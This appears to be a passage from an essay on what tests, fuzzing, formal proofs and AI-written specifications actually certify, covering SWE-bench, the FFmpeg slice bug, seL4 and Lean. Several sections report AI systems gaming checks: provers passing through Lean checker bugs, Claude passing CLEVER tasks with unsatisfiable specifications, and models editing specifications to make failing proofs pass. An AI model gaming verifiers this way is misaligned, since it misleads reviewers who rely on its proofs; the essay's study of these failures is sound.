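Some of the rejected patches may be acceptable, because a test can be overspecified, meaning that it requires something the specification does not. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) studies such tests. Yu and colleagues tried to loosen tests that depended too closely on the developers' fix, but they relied on language models to identify those tests, so the one-in-five figure is an estimate.

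Patches can also pass because nobody runs the relevant tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that the benchmark's checks skipped test files that the developers' fix had not changed. A patch could break a feature tested in one of those files and still count as a solution.

Gao traced how one wrong patch passed. Programs often hold output briefly and send it in batches, and a "flush" command sends it immediately. In Django, calling flush on a certain output object had no effect. The official test wrote some text, called flush, wrote more text, and checked that a flush had happened at some point. The patch from Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, made Django flush after every write. Calling flush directly still did nothing, but the writes triggered enough flushes for the test to pass.

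The patch passed every official test that Gao selected but introduced a new bug. Output objects that could write but not flush had worked before and now caused an error. Gao exposed the original fault by clearing the record of earlier flushes just before the test called flush. A reviewer who saw only the test results could not have told this patch from a correct one.

### Five million runs of a faulty line

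In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, software that many programs use to play and convert video. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem.

The announcement doesn't explain where the figure comes from or what counts as a hit. A video decoder may run one line thousands of times for a single picture. If this line ran once for every 16-by-16-pixel block, five million hits would amount to only about 20 seconds of high-definition video. The testing was far more extensive if each hit was a separate test file, which is plausible because *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes researchers feeding FFmpeg millions of randomly generated videos.

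How many times tests run a line of code matters less than the values the program holds when the line runs. FFmpeg's H.264 decoder divides each picture into slices and keeps a table of which slice each block belongs to. It first fills the table with 65,535, which means "no slice". Ordinary video has only a few slices per picture, so no slice has that number. But an attacker can build a picture with 65,536 slices, numbered from 0 to 65,535. The decoder then treats an empty position next to the picture as part of the last slice and writes outside the allocated memory.

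A test that used a few slices could run the line any number of times without triggering the fault. Someone reading the code could notice that the slice counter had no upper limit while the table could hold only 65,536 different values, but human reviewers had missed this too. Carlini and colleagues trace the underlying mistake to 2003 and say a 2010 rewrite turned it into a vulnerability. They don't consider it critical, because an attacker could write only a few bytes.

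PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that FFmpeg's developers thanked Anthropic for the patches. The case doesn't show that only Mythos could have found the bug. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that earlier models might have found such vulnerabilities if someone had spent as much money on the search.

### Code that no test ran

Coverage is most informative about the code that tests didn't run. If no test ran a line, the tests provide no evidence that the line works. When Inozemtseva and Holmes measured five programs, Joda Time's tests ran 91% of its statements, while those of HSQLDB, a database, ran 27%. HSQLDB's tests could all have passed even if the other 73% of its statements would have failed when run.

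A project's overall coverage figure can hide untested lines in the change under review. A project with 90% coverage might receive a 40-line change that no test runs, and the figure would barely move. A coverage report for the change would list those 40 lines as untested. If an AI reviewer says the change is correct and all tests pass, its reading of the code is the only evidence that those lines work.

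## What a fuzzing campaign without crashes shows

A fuzzer generates its own inputs, so it can test a program on far more inputs than a person or an AI model could write one by one. According to *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source software, generated some 10 trillion inputs a day. By 2024 the service covered more than 1,250 projects (*Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with AI in OSS-Fuzz*, 2024). AI reviewers can run fuzzers too, and may report that a campaign (a run of one fuzzer on one program) found no crashes. Statistical methods can turn that result into an upper limit on how often the program fails, but only for inputs like the ones the fuzzer generated and only for failures it could detect.

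### How a fuzzer works

Someone first writes a harness, a small program that takes bytes from the fuzzer and passes them to the code under test. For the averaging function, the harness would split 16 bytes into two 64-bit numbers and call the function with them. For an image library, it would pass on the bytes as an image file. The fuzzer can test only the code that its harness reaches.

The fuzzer also needs seeds, which are example inputs such as a few valid images. It picks a seed, mutates it by changing it at random points, and runs the program on the result.

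Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided. A special compiler adds instructions to the program that record which parts of the code each input runs. If a mutated input reaches a new part, the fuzzer keeps it as another seed. Suppose a program checks the first four bytes of a file one at a time and rejects the file at the first wrong byte. Random four-byte strings would pass about once in 4.3 billion tries. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the first input with one correct byte, mutates it until a second byte is correct, and so on. If each mutation replaces one of the four bytes with a random value, and the fuzzer always mutates its newest seed, it will pass the check after about 4,000 tries on average.

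Finally, the fuzzer needs a way to detect the many faults that don't cause a crash by themselves. For example, a program that reads just past the end of a block of memory often carries on with whatever data is there. Programmers therefore compile the program with sanitizers, which add checks that report certain errors as soon as they happen. AddressSanitizer detects memory errors, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer detects operations whose result the C and C++ standards leave undefined.

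A fuzzer finds the overflow in the averaging function only if something detects it. About a quarter of random 64-bit pairs make the sum overflow. In C, UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer would probably report this within the first few inputs. In Java, the sum wraps round without any error, so a fuzzer could call the function a trillion times, get about 250 billion wrong answers and report no crashes. To catch the fault, the harness would have to check the answer, for example by testing that the average lies between the two inputs.

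### Three divided by the number of inputs

Suppose that each input has the same probability p of making the program fail, independently of the others, and that the alarm notices every failure. The chance that n inputs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a campaign without failures would be very surprising. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of such a campaign is exactly 5%:

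(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

After a billion inputs without a failure, the upper bound is therefore 3 in a billion. The earlier figure of 149 planted bugs for a recall of 98% comes from the same rule, since 3/149 is about 2%.

The bound limits how often the program fails, and a program that fails very rarely still has a bug. A website that handles a billion requests a day could fail three times every day without exceeding the bound. The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above 3 in a billion, fewer than one campaign in 20 would finish without a failure. It does not mean that the program has a 95% chance of being free of bugs.

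### Behaviours seen only once

A campaign also produces information about inputs that didn't cause a failure. Böhme compares a fuzzer to an ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest and records their species. Each input is an insect, and the path it takes through the program is its species. If the ecologist has caught many of the species only once, the forest probably has many more that haven't been caught.

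The discovery probability is the chance that the next input shows behaviour not seen before in the campaign. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed a way to estimate such probabilities while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. If f1 is the number of behaviours that have appeared exactly once in n inputs, the estimate is

f1 / n

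For example, if 50 paths have each appeared exactly once in 100 million inputs, the discovery probability is about 1 in 2 million, so the fuzzer should need about two million more inputs to find a new path.

This works because f1/n is the chance that an input removed at random from the campaign would have been new to the rest. An input is new to the rest only if no other input took its path, which is true of f1 of the n inputs. A path with probability p adds p × (1 − p)^n to the true discovery probability and p × (1 − p)^(n−1) to the expected value of f1/n, and these are almost equal. The formula doesn't require knowing how many paths the program has.

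Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, which gives an estimated probability of about 7 in a million that the next input would take a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to 8 in 10 million. AFL found no crashes during the week.

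Böhme uses the discovery probability as an upper bound on the chance that the next input reveals a vulnerability, since an input that causes the first crash also counts as new behaviour. If the inputs are independent, the 3/n rule gives a much smaller upper bound on the chance of a crash. After 24 hours it would be 2.4 in 100 million, about a thirtieth of f1/n. f1/n is mainly useful for showing whether the fuzzer is still reaching new behaviour. Once it stops doing so, there is little left to find with that fuzzer and harness.

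Böhme disagrees with Dijkstra and concludes that testing can show "that bugs are absent with a certain likelihood", equal to one minus the discovery probability. For libjpeg-turbo after 24 hours, that would be 99.99992%. But this is the chance that the next input shows nothing new. If a program fails on only one of 2^128 possible inputs, the discovery probability can be almost zero even though the bug exists. Elsewhere in the paper, Böhme describes the number more accurately as the share of inputs the fuzzer can generate that should run without crashing.

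Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, also answers an older objection by the computer scientist John Rushby. Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because a slightly heavier load has a slightly larger effect. Programs can behave completely differently when one bit changes, so Rushby saw little reason to expect untested cases to resemble tested ones. Böhme replies that modern statistical estimates don't assume that small changes have small effects. That is right for claims about proportions. A pollster can estimate how a country will vote without assuming that neighbours vote alike. But a fuzzing campaign can't establish what the program will do with a particular untested input, just as a poll can't establish how a particular person will vote.

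### Fuzzers that change their own odds

Both formulas assume that every input comes from the same distribution, but a coverage-guided fuzzer breaks this assumption by design. Suppose a crash lies behind the four-byte check described above. At the start of the campaign, the next input has almost no chance of reaching it. Once the fuzzer has a seed with three correct bytes, the chance is about 1 in 1,000. Even a large number of earlier inputs is therefore poor evidence about what the next one will do.

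Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that the standard estimates substantially understate the risk for guided fuzzers. An engineer who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer. The paper also proposed new estimates that account for how the odds change during a campaign.

The libjpeg-turbo campaign shows signs of the same problem. After 24 hours, AFL had found about 5,100 paths. Using Chao's formula with inputs in place of reviewers, Böhme estimated that this was 98% of the paths it could reach. That left about 110 to find, but AFL found roughly 300 more over the next six days. Chao's formula gives a lower bound on the total, so the estimate would be expected to fall somewhat short even without guidance.

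The estimate can also be too high. Fuzzers often count pieces of code instead of whole paths, and one input can reach many new pieces at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the hundredth input enters a long, unexplored part of a program. The number of code blocks seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and f1/n becomes 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one such block. There are three, so the estimate is 3%.

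They tested this method on the font library FreeType with guidance switched off. After 24 hours, 59 inputs had reached a total of 425 pieces of code that no other input had reached. The fuzzer then ran as many inputs again as it had in those 24 hours, and 58 of them reached new code. Across eight programs, the new method's median error was a fifth of the old one's. A version for guided fuzzers also reduced the error, in some cases by a factor of ten.

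Researchers have not settled when such estimates become trustworthy for guided fuzzers. One proposal is to wait until the number of pieces of code seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice, on the theory that guidance makes little difference by then. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test this, partly on artificial programs for which the exact amount of reachable code is known. For now, a discovery probability from a guided campaign is best read as a rough guide to whether the campaign is still making progress.

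### Inputs that an attacker chooses

Even a perfect estimate applies to only one population of inputs, and the same program can be reliable for one user but unreliable for another. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that test results predict a program's reliability only if the tests are statistically representative of real use.

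An attacker is an extreme case of a different user. Once an attacker finds an input that causes a failure, however rare, they can send it every time, making their failure rate 100%. The 3/n rule can therefore help estimate how often accidental failures will happen, but not what a determined attacker can do.

A long campaign still makes an attack harder, because attackers first have to find an input that triggers a bug, and many of them use fuzzers too. Someone who runs the same fuzzer with the same harness and seeds will probably find little that the defenders missed. But other attackers can use different tools. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* describes how a new fuzzer made of five lines of Python can find many good bugs in a product that earlier fuzzers had already tested. It suggests that 12 different fuzzers running for a month should find more bugs than one fuzzer would in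 a year. A campaign that has stopped finding bugs may have reached the limits of its fuzzer while many bugs remain in the program.

### A billion hours without a failure

Some software has to be so reliable that testing can't establish that it meets the requirement. A common requirement for equipment on passenger aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

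Under the 3/n rule, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one computer, to be 95% confident that the software met a requirement of at most one failure per billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed, and 10,000 copies running at once would run for an average of about 114 years before one of them failed.

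Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by another route. They start with an observer who knows nothing about the software's failure rate. If the software then runs for t0 hours without failing, the observer's probability that it will run for another t hours is

t0 / (t0 + t)

Software that has run for a thousand hours without a failure has only a 50% chance of running for another thousand without one. For the same chance of a billion more failure-free hours, it must already have run for a billion.

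Faster testing helps when a system receives inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day, and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, about 1.3 years of testing would be enough to expect one failure at their target rate. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that speed would save no time. A cloud provider could now simulate a million copies of the system at once and cut 1.14 million years of testing to just over one. But the simulated flights would have to include rare conditions as often as real flights do, and an error of one in a billion in the simulation would invalidate the result.

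### The probability that software never fails

Engineers put such software into aircraft, so they must have another reason to trust it. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes one. Assessors estimate the probability that a program is "perfect", meaning it will never have a critical failure however long it runs, instead of estimating how often it fails. Evidence for this can come from a simple design, careful analysis and formal proof, as well as from tests.

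Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody expected it to be perfect, but it had to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. The backup is much simpler and doesn't rely on software. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the backup is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby show that the two systems will then fail together on at most 1/1,000 × 1/100 of demands, or 1 in 100,000.

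Multiplying two failure rates is usually wrong, as it is with two reviewers' miss rates, because both systems may fail on the same difficult cases. It works here because whether the backup is imperfect doesn't vary from one demand to the next, and because the calculation assumes that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does. Both systems could still share a mistake in their requirements. Littlewood and Rushby suggest adding 1 in 100,000 for that, which would double the total in this example.

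Let P be the probability that a program is perfect, and q its failure rate per input if it isn't. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give the chance that it will survive n inputs as

P + (1 − P) × (1 − q)^n

This never falls below P, however large n becomes. A 99% probability of perfection therefore means at least a 99% chance of no failures over the lifetimes of all aircraft of one type, which no feasible amount of testing could establish.

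Runs without failures can raise the probability of perfection. By Bayes' rule, after n of them it is

P / (P + (1 − P) × (1 − q)^n)

The table shows the result for a program that starts with a 50% chance of being perfect.

| Failure rate if the program is faulty | Probability of perfection after a million clean inputs | After a billion clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 73% | over 99.99% |
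| 1 in a billion | 50.02% | 73% |
| 1 in a trillion | 50% | 50.02% |

A billion clean inputs practically rule out a fault that appears once in a million inputs, but they are almost no evidence against one that appears once in a trillion. Nobody knows in advance how rare a hidden fault is, so we can't use the table to calculate the probability that a real program has no faults.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, get round this by using whichever failure rate gives the worst prediction. Suppose the software in a fleet of cars has a 50% chance of being perfect and runs for a year without failing. If x is the chance that a faulty version would have survived that year, the chance of a second year without failures is

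(0.5 + 0.5x²) / (0.5 + 0.5x)

This is lowest when x is about 0.41, so the chance of another good year is at least 83%, whatever the failure rate. A fault more obvious than that would probably have shown up in the first year, and a rarer one probably won't show up in the second. If the software starts with a 90% chance of being perfect, the minimum is 97%. These minimums fall over longer periods. With a 50% starting chance, the minimum for the next ten years is only about 60%, and it eventually falls back to 50%.

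The starting probability matters most, and for ordinary software it is often very low. In the earlier Poisson example, the chance that no bugs remained after a review was 98.5% for a small change but about 0.25% for a whole codebase. Littlewood and Rushby intend their argument for systems simple enough that perfection is plausible. A short function may be that simple, but a large application hardly ever is.

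### Bugs that survive years of fuzzing

When a fuzzer finds a bug, it usually finds it early. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021) examined 23,907 bugs in 316 projects and reported that OSS-Fuzz detected most of them quickly. It took longer to detect flaky bugs, which don't appear every time the program runs on the same input. The study leaves out bugs that OSS-Fuzz never found, some of which have been in heavily tested software for decades.

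Often no harness reaches the faulty code. In November 2024, Google reported that harnesses written or improved by AI had exposed 26 vulnerabilities in open-source projects. One, in the encryption library OpenSSL, had probably been there for about 20 years, and Google said that the existing harnesses written by people could not have found it. OpenSSL's fuzzers could have run those harnesses for another decade without a crash, and the 3/n bound would have kept falling even though the vulnerability was still there. AI can now write many more harnesses than people had time for, but these can call a function in a way the real program never does. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) notes that fuzzers sometimes report a bug after simulating an impossible situation.

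Other bugs appear only when the program reaches a rare state. By September 2024, OSS-Fuzz had reported more than 400 bugs in FFmpeg, according to *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with AI in OSS-Fuzz*, but the vulnerability that needed a picture with 65,536 slices was still there in 2026. Coverage guidance gives little help with such a bug, because a picture with 20 slices runs much the same code as one with 10, so the fuzzer is unlikely to keep it as a step towards 65,536. Many faults are also rarely triggered in ordinary use. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

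Finally, a fuzzer may trigger a vulnerability without reporting it. Böhme gives the example of an attack that gains extra privileges, which a fuzzer can't recognise unless someone has written a check for it. The online shop's missing ownership check is similar. A fuzzer could request every invoice in the shop while logged in as the wrong customer, receive them all, and record millions of successful runs. No sanitizer detects this, because the program uses memory correctly. A programmer or an AI model would have to add a rule to the harness that stops the program whenever it returns an invoice to a user who neither owns it nor works for the shop. The fuzzer would then probably find the vulnerability within seconds.

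## What formal proofs and static analysis certify

Unlike a fuzzing campaign, a formal proof can cover every possible input, including those an attacker chooses. The seL4 project, which develops a formally proved operating-system kernel, says that proof can therefore show the absence of bugs, not just their presence. Brucker makes a more careful claim in *Dijkstra's Aircraft*, that verification shows the absence of certain bugs, relative to a formal description of how programs behave.

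A proof checker is a program that checks every step of a proof, so a team can accept a proof from an AI model it doesn't trust. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes encryption code whose proofs are written in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Reviewers of that code don't need to read the proofs, but they do need to judge whether the specification is right, whether it covers the properties that matter, and what the proofs assume.

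### What a proof about a sorting function covers

A function's specification usually has a precondition, which must be true of the input, and a postcondition, which must be true of the result. A proof shows that for every input that meets the precondition, the function gives a result that meets the postcondition.

Suppose the averaging function has a precondition that both numbers are between 0 and 2^62 − 1. Their sum is then at most 2^63 − 2, which fits in 64 bits, so the function can't overflow. This argument covers all 2^124 permitted pairs. But the precondition moves the problem to the calling code, which must never pass a larger number. The proof also has to use the computer's actual arithmetic. Bentley missed the overflow in his proof of binary search because he treated integers as if they had no upper limit.

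Loops need an extra step in a proof because the number of times they will run isn't known in advance. For example, a function might sort a list by inserting each element into its place among the earlier ones. After k insertions, the first k elements are in order. This is true after the first insertion, since a single element is always in order, and each later insertion keeps it true. When the loop ends, the whole list is therefore in order, whatever its length. A statement that stays true after every pass through a loop is called a loop invariant, and finding the right one is often the hardest part of a proof.

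The postcondition "the output is in order" is too weak for a sorting function, because a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The table shows which outputs each of three possible postconditions accepts for the input 3, 1, 3.

| Output | In order | In order, with the same values | In order, with each value the same number of times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 3 (correct) | accept | accept | accept |
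| empty list | accept | reject | reject |
| 1, 3 | accept | accept | reject |
| 3, 1, 3 | reject | reject | reject |

A function can satisfy the strictest postcondition, which allows only the correct output, and still take a year to run or use all the computer's memory. With encryption code, an attacker may be able to work out a secret key from how long the program takes. The programmers who wrote the encryption code verified in Lean used a style meant to prevent this. They proved that the code computes the right results, but not that its timing leaks nothing.

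### Two bugs that a proof didn't cover

A program with a valid proof can still have a bug if the specification is too weak, if the proof covers only part of the program, or if something in the trusted base is faulty. The trusted base is everything the proof assumes is correct, such as the hardware, the compiler and the proof checker.

lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library that AI agents wrote and proved in Lean, illustrates all three problems. Slides from Lean (2026) announce that an AI "proved the code correct" and show one of the theorems. It states that compressing data and then decompressing it gives back the original, as long as the data is no larger than a limit the caller sets. That is a valuable guarantee, but two functions that simply returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it. (lean-zip has other proofs about the compression format, and it passed zlib's test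 suite.)

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a researcher had Claude attack the lean-zip library in April 2026. The researcher first removed the theorems and documentation, in case Claude would give up if it knew the code had been proved correct. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. In 105 million runs, they found no memory errors in the library's own code but exposed two other bugs.

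One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP file headers, which no theorems covered. That code uses the file size stated in the header without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. If n is 2^64 − 1, the sum wraps round to 23, as it does in the averaging function. The program can then write far more data than the space holds. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 at the time, and the proofs couldn't reveal it because they assume the runtime works.

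### What seL4 and CompCert take for granted

A similar pattern appeared in CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that its main stages preserve the meaning of the programs it translates. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested it with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program has only one correct result, so if two compilers' versions behave differently, at least one compiler is wrong. Csmith found more than 325 bugs in mainstream compilers. For example, one version of GCC compiled a function incorrectly, so that it treated 1 as greater than 255.

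Csmith also found bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code, all of them in parts without proofs. According to a passage from the paper quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), the team spent about six years of processor time on CompCert and found no bugs in its middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in those stages. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors.

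seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart. The original paper, *seL4*, reports a proof that the kernel's C code matches its specification, on the assumption that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are correct. The project has since removed the compiler from that list for some types of processor, by proving that the compiled program matches the C code.

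seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what remains. The proof takes for granted about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. It also assumes that the hardware works, that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, and that no device overwrites the kernel's memory. Some devices, such as network cards, can write to memory directly, so a faulty driver for one of them could break the kernel despite the proof. The proof that secrets don't leak leaves out timing. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists timing protection and a version for several processor cores as work in progress.

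The seL4 team argues that such a list of assumptions is an advantage, because people can inspect a few small pieces of code much more carefully than a whole kernel. This is right, but the list is useful only if someone checks that each assumption holds on the system they run.

Testing can help check a proof's assumptions. Brucker asks whether a passenger would rather board a new aircraft that has been formally verified but never flown or one with 1,000 successful test flights. Most people would choose the second, because test flights also test the engines, the sensors and everything else the proof assumes will work. Brucker recommends proving the most critical parts of a system correct and testing the whole system.

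### False proofs that Lean accepted

The proof checker is part of the trusted base too. Errors in it are a bigger concern when AI models write the proofs, because the models are good at finding flaws in checkers. According to seL4's page, such an error is very unlikely and readers should worry about the other assumptions first, which was sensible advice when people wrote the proofs.

On 25 July 2026, someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. According to a security notice from Openwall (2026), both Lean's kernel (the small program that checks its proofs) and an independent checker called nanoda accepted it. Three days later, another researcher traced the false proof to a bug in the kernel. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), the bug let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, true or false. nanoda didn't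 have this bug, but it had a different one, and a single proof could exploit both. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, said, "This is going to keep happening." Lean has since fixed another kernel bug that let through a false proof, which nanoda also accepted.

A proof can also rely on more than the kernel. Lean's `native_decide` command runs compiled code and accepts the answer as a step in the proof, which adds the whole compiler to the trusted base. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a bogus proof that exploited this. In an extreme case, Lean's logical definition of one text operation returned an empty string, while the compiled version returned the entire original text. Together, these results implied that an empty string equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement can be proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem.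 The kernel was sound, and Lean's list of the axioms behind the proof showed that the proof used `native_decide`.

Someone writing an honest proof is very unlikely to hit such a bug. The risk is greater when developers train an AI to produce any proof that the checker accepts. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found at least three claimed proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI model, that passed only because a bug made an older version of Lean report success without a complete proof. A team that receives a proof from an AI should therefore check it with an up-to-date version of Lean and at least one independent checker, and look at the list of axioms the proof uses.

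### How well AI writes proofs

Proofs used to take so much expert work that few programs had them, but AI is quickly changing this. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) gave nine models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. Counting a task as solved if any model succeeded, the models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to an automatic solver, whereas Lean usually needs more of the steps spelled out. By the same count, the models solved 25% of the tasks from VERINA, an earlier Lean benchmark.

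On CLEVER, another Lean benchmark, they solved only 8% of 161 tasks. Eight months later, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested newer models on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each wrote and proved programs for about 65% of them. The newer models also had better tools, including search over Lean's theorem library, so not all of the gain comes from the models.

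Most of the remaining failures came from flaws in the benchmark. Sosso and colleagues found that 80 of CLEVER's 161 human-written specifications were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's developers accepted every finding. On the tasks with sound specifications, Opus 4.6 succeeded 90% of the time and GPT-5.4 92%.

Many of the 80 errors were slips in writing Lean. In 15 specifications, the writer used "and" instead of "if". Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, if the list isn't empty. Written as "the list isn't empty and the result is its largest number", the condition is false for an empty list whatever the function returns, so no program can satisfy it. Other specifications were too weak. Opus 4.6 proved programs correct against 34 of the flawed specifications, and GPT-5.4 against 33. Those proofs were valid, but they showed that the programs met specifications that didn't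 match the tasks.

Bursuc and colleagues found the same problem in a small sample of their own successful results. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language.

### When AI writes the specification too

Programmers without a formal specification may ask an AI to write one. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes specification as an increasingly important barrier as models get better at code and proofs. When Opus 4.6 wrote the specification, the program and the proof for CLEVER's tasks, it succeeded on 96% of the possible ones. But the tasks were short single functions, and the model itself judged whether its specifications matched them, although Sosso and colleagues also inspected its work.

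*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested the specifications that models wrote for 581 harder problems from programming contests. Opus 4.6 wrote a specification that passed every test for 51% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex for 58%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 78%. Many failures were not due to the difficulty of the problem itself. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a correct Python program in 153 of the 187 cases where it got the specification wrong and the researchers could also test its code.

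The AI may also see the code before it writes the specification. Suppose a sorting function wrongly drops repeated values. An AI that reads the code might specify that the output contains each distinct value once, in order. The proof then succeeds and makes the bug look intentional, just as a fault-enforcing test does.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how often faulty programs pass verification because a model wrote a flawed specification. They asked three models to write specifications for 903 faulty C programs, giving a description of what each program should do without saying that the programs were faulty. About a quarter of the programs got a specification that matched the description. Depending on the model, between 33 and 83 of the faulty programs passed verification. More than half of these passed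 because the model had copied the program's mistake into the specification, and the rest because the specification was too weak to expose the mistake.

The researchers also gave the models 500 correct programs, so the formula for the value of a clean report applies here too. The table shows the chance that a program is faulty after it passes, given a 5% chance beforehand.

| Model that wrote the specification | Faulty programs that passed | Correct programs that passed | Remaining risk |
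|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.7% | 25.2% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7.6% | 15.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.2% | 14.6% | 3.2% |

When an AI has also written the specification, code that passes a formal verifier can be about as risky as code that passes a review. The models tested had their reasoning mode switched off, and the verifier stopped after 30 seconds, so current agents would probably get more correct programs through. They might also get more faulty programs through, because better proof-writing would help them verify a program against a specification that copies its bug.

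Having the AI work out the specification from the description before it sees the code made almost no difference on its own in Wang and colleagues' test. The share of faulty programs with a matching specification rose from 25.0% to 25.1%, and then to 29.5% when the models could also revise their work using the verifier's feedback and an AI judge. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with revisions than without. When a proof fails, the model has to decide whether the program or the specification is wrong, and it can remove the failure by changing the specification.

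People can check the specification, but they may not do it well. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, argues that programmers who rely on AI tend to accept whatever it proposes, so their approval is the weakest point in a system that keeps asking them to approve specifications. Shorter specifications would help, and *Intent Formalization* (2026) suggests having people review class invariants, the properties that must always hold for a whole module, since one well-chosen invariant can replace hundreds of single-function specifications.

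### Testing a specification

A specification can be wrong in either direction, so a test needs examples that it should accept and examples that it should reject. Agarwal and colleagues used four groups:

- valid inputs, which the precondition should accept
- invalid inputs, which it should reject
- correct outputs, which the postcondition should accept
- wrong outputs, which it should reject

One example is a function that should return the first position of a value in a sorted list. If the list is 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and the value is 20, the correct answer is position 1, counting from 0. If the specification requires only that the returned position hold a 20, it accepts position 3 as well as the correct answer. Only testing the specification with a wrong output reveals the problem.

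GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications accepted all the valid inputs and correct outputs in 77% of the problems, but also rejected all the invalid inputs and wrong outputs in only 58%. Many of the bad examples came from "hacks", inputs that contestants had designed to break one another's programs. Asking an AI to judge the specifications was less reliable than testing them this way. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged 191 of its own specifications that the tests had shown to be wrong, it approved 49.

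A team can do much the same with whole programs by writing a few that are deliberately wrong, such as a sorting function that returns an empty list or one that drops repeated values, and trying to prove each one correct. If a proof succeeds, the specification is too weak. A failed proof is weaker evidence, because the prover may have run out of time, so it is better to find a specific output that the specification rejects. Real bugs are good test cases too. *Intent Formalization* reports that AI-written postconditions caught one in eight of the real bugs in a collection from large Java projects, though that result comes from older models.

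The team should also check that some program can satisfy the specification and that some input meets the precondition. If no input meets the precondition, every program is trivially correct. CLEVER's scoring had a similar flaw. It accepted an AI's specification if the AI could prove it equivalent to the reference, but any two specifications that no program can satisfy count as equivalent. Claude passed two tasks this way.

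As with programs, passing such tests doesn't prove that a specification is right.

### When a static analyser gives no warnings

Static analysis tools examine code without running it. A sound analyser never misses an error of the kinds it covers. If it gives no warnings, the program has none of those errors on any input, provided that the analyser works correctly and its assumptions hold. Astrée, which checks C code for safety-critical systems, is designed to be sound.

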